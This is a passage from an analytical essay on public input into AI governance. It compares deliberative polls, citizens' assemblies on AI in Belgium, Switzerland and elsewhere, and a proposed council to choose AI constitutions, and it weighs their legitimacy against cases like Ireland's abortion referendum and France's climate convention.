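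Colorado's government relied on a different group. That same month, Governor Polis assembled industry, civil rights and privacy experts, who worked out of public view and unanimously agreed on a plan by March 2026 (Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026)). Their proposal became the basis of the replacement law (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)), which had broad bipartisan support when Polis signed it in May (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). The poll was timely and asked about the relevant law, but a university had organized it, and members of the governor's group had far more influence.

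In November 2025 the lab held a larger poll, this time for companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. It covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents needed the user's approval before completing an action. Executives at Meta and Cohere praised the exercise in the announcement but did not promise to follow its results.

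### Citizens' assemblies

The members of a *citizens' assembly* have to produce recommendations together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) outlines the usual steps. Organizers invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who accept, usually adjusting it so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear evidence, question experts, discuss what they heard and vote on recommendations. The government then decides what to do with them. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such bodies permanent.

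Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The organizers wrote to 16,200 people and selected 60 of the 1,170 who signed up, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Members received €320 each for three weekends. They considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. They approved nine key messages almost unanimously, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that the EU should lead on global agreements.

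The panel came too late to influence the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it between the panel's first and second weekends. A statement on the website of Press Club, a Brussels venue for journalists, acknowledged "some distance" between the Act and the members' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. An official promised to pass the panel's messages on to politicians. But the organizers had asked for broad visions instead of recommendations, so governments had little to adopt or reject.

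Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that the panel served to make existing policy look publicly supported. They watched the sessions and found that most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organizers also changed the choice of experts for the last weekend because they thought the early discussions had been too critical of AI. This evidence is serious because whoever picks the experts can steer the members. But the final text was more critical than Petit and Oleart suggest. It included a warning that monopolies could endanger democracy and a suggestion to tax robots, a measure technology companies had not been seeking.

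In November 2025 two Swiss universities organized a citizens' assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking region. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that of 7,000 people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered but 7% of the volunteers. A lottery can partly correct for politics or education, but it can only choose among people who want to spend four days discussing AI. The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work created by humans. No public authority had convened the assembly, so none was obliged to respond to the proposals.

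In July 2026, a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, presented the county council with recommendations on the county's own use of AI, including staff training and regular public reports (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026)). Ireland may go further and hold a national assembly. Its parliamentary committee on AI has recommended one twice, first in the report summarized in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

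### A council to choose AI's values

AI companies write documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values and rules they train their models to follow. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would choose among such documents for the US government:

1. A lottery selects 100 people for two-year terms, and they first spend three months learning about AI.
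2. AI companies, nonprofits and universities submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they gather 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The Commerce Department's testing center checks the submissions and evaluates how models trained on them perform.
4. The Council picks three.
5. To qualify for federal contracts, a company has to train its model on one of the three.
6. After two years, the next Council keeps, amends or replaces them.

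Companies could refuse and give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few will, and thinks other large buyers would adopt the same standard. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) point out that governments already depend on these systems. California gave state employees an AI assistant in September 2025, and North Dakota's legislative staff began using AI to summarize bills the next month.

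The Council would have less power than its name suggests. It would choose among submitted constitutions but not write them, and if the best submissions came from AI companies, it might approve three that were already in use. The testing center, whose staff have reportedly been answering informally to the White House, would analyze the submissions and help prepare the members' training. Anyone outside the industry would need to run a signature campaign to submit a constitution by petition. Because a constitution governs how a model behaves, choosing one would not replace tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

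If a president created the Council by executive order, the next president could abolish it the same way. Companies that had trained models to meet its standard might prefer to keep it, but those that disliked the standard would be glad to see it abolished.

### Ireland's referendum and France's climate convention

Assemblies on other subjects have had more time to show results. From 1983, Ireland's constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out almost all abortions. An assembly recommended changing this provision, a parliamentary committee examined its recommendations, and the government held the referendum that the constitution required for an amendment.

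French President Emmanuel Macron convened an assembly on climate policy in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations.

| | Ireland, abortion | France, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 citizens and a judge as chair | 150 citizens |
| Meetings | Five weekends, 2016–2017 | Seven sessions, 2019–2020 |
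| Recommendations | 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 149 proposals |
| What followed | 66.4% voted in the 2018 referendum to remove the ban | By one 2021 count, about 10% accepted intact, 37% altered or weakened, 53% rejected |

The French count comes from Reporterre, an environmental news site, and the government's own count was much more favorable. Macron rejected three proposals at once, including a tax on large dividends. The assembly wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had used their work.

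Ireland's assembly dealt with a yes-or-no question that only voters could settle. The French proposals affected dozens of industries, and each proposal could be weakened separately without a public vote. The same government that had asked for the proposals weakened them.

Ireland is also a poor example of policy made without a mass movement. Campaigners had fought over the abortion ban for 35 years, and thousands of volunteers went door to door before the referendum. Voters also don't always follow an assembly's recommendations. In British Columbia, an assembly's plan for a new electoral system won 57.7% of the vote in 2005 but needed 60%, and it won 39% in a second referendum four years later. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording.

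### Whether a small sample can authorize a policy

Lafont's objection to rule by experts also applies to assemblies. She argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. As quoted by Petit and Oleart, she writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Making the sample more representative doesn't solve this. Members start out resembling the public, but they hear evidence and change their minds. If they end up disagreeing with the public, they can no longer claim to speak for it, and if they still agree, an ordinary poll would have given the same answer.

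On a five-point scale, the Belgian panel members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 over the three weekends, while their average rating of AI as a threat to employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned something, or the choice of experts may have swayed them, and other Belgians had no easy way to tell which.

One reply is that an assembly can inform the public without deciding for it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and colleagues, suggests that news coverage and advocates can carry the participants' reasons to everyone else, who may then find them convincing. Lafont accepts assemblies in this role. Ireland went further by holding a referendum, which authorized the decision after an assembly had helped frame the question. Political theorist Hélène Landemore has more confidence in assemblies themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026),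 she proposes a global one, independent of governments and AI companies, to set the speed of AI development. Lafont's objection would apply especially strongly to this proposal, because no worldwide electorate could approve or reject the result.

Technology might let many more people take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf in a discussion of how to divide an AI safety budget. Most of the 746 participants preferred to join the discussion themselves. In simulations, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, so people who are good at instructing agents could gain an unfair advantage.

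### No voters to punish a repeal

An assembly drawn by lot has no voters of its own and disbands after a few weekends. The 60 members of the Belgian assembly are too few to punish a government at the next election for ignoring them. An assembly makes repealing a policy put more votes at risk only if the wider public hears about its recommendations and cares about them. The Belgian members said in their report that they were surprised by how little interest the country's media had shown.

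A permanent assembly could object when a government dropped its recommendations. A referendum can go further by creating a legal barrier to reversal. Irish politicians can still amend the abortion law that followed the 2018 vote, but they can't restore the constitutional ban without another referendum.

The United States has no national referendum, but many states let citizens vote on laws. In California, legislators can't repeal a law passed by initiative without voters' approval, unless the law itself allows it. If an assembly drafted a testing rule for AI models and Californians passed it as an initiative, a new governor and legislature generally could not repeal it on their own, though Congress could still override it. But in 2026, getting such a law onto the ballot took more than half a million signatures. Collecting them and winning the vote would require the kind of campaign that assemblies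 are supposed to make unnecessary.
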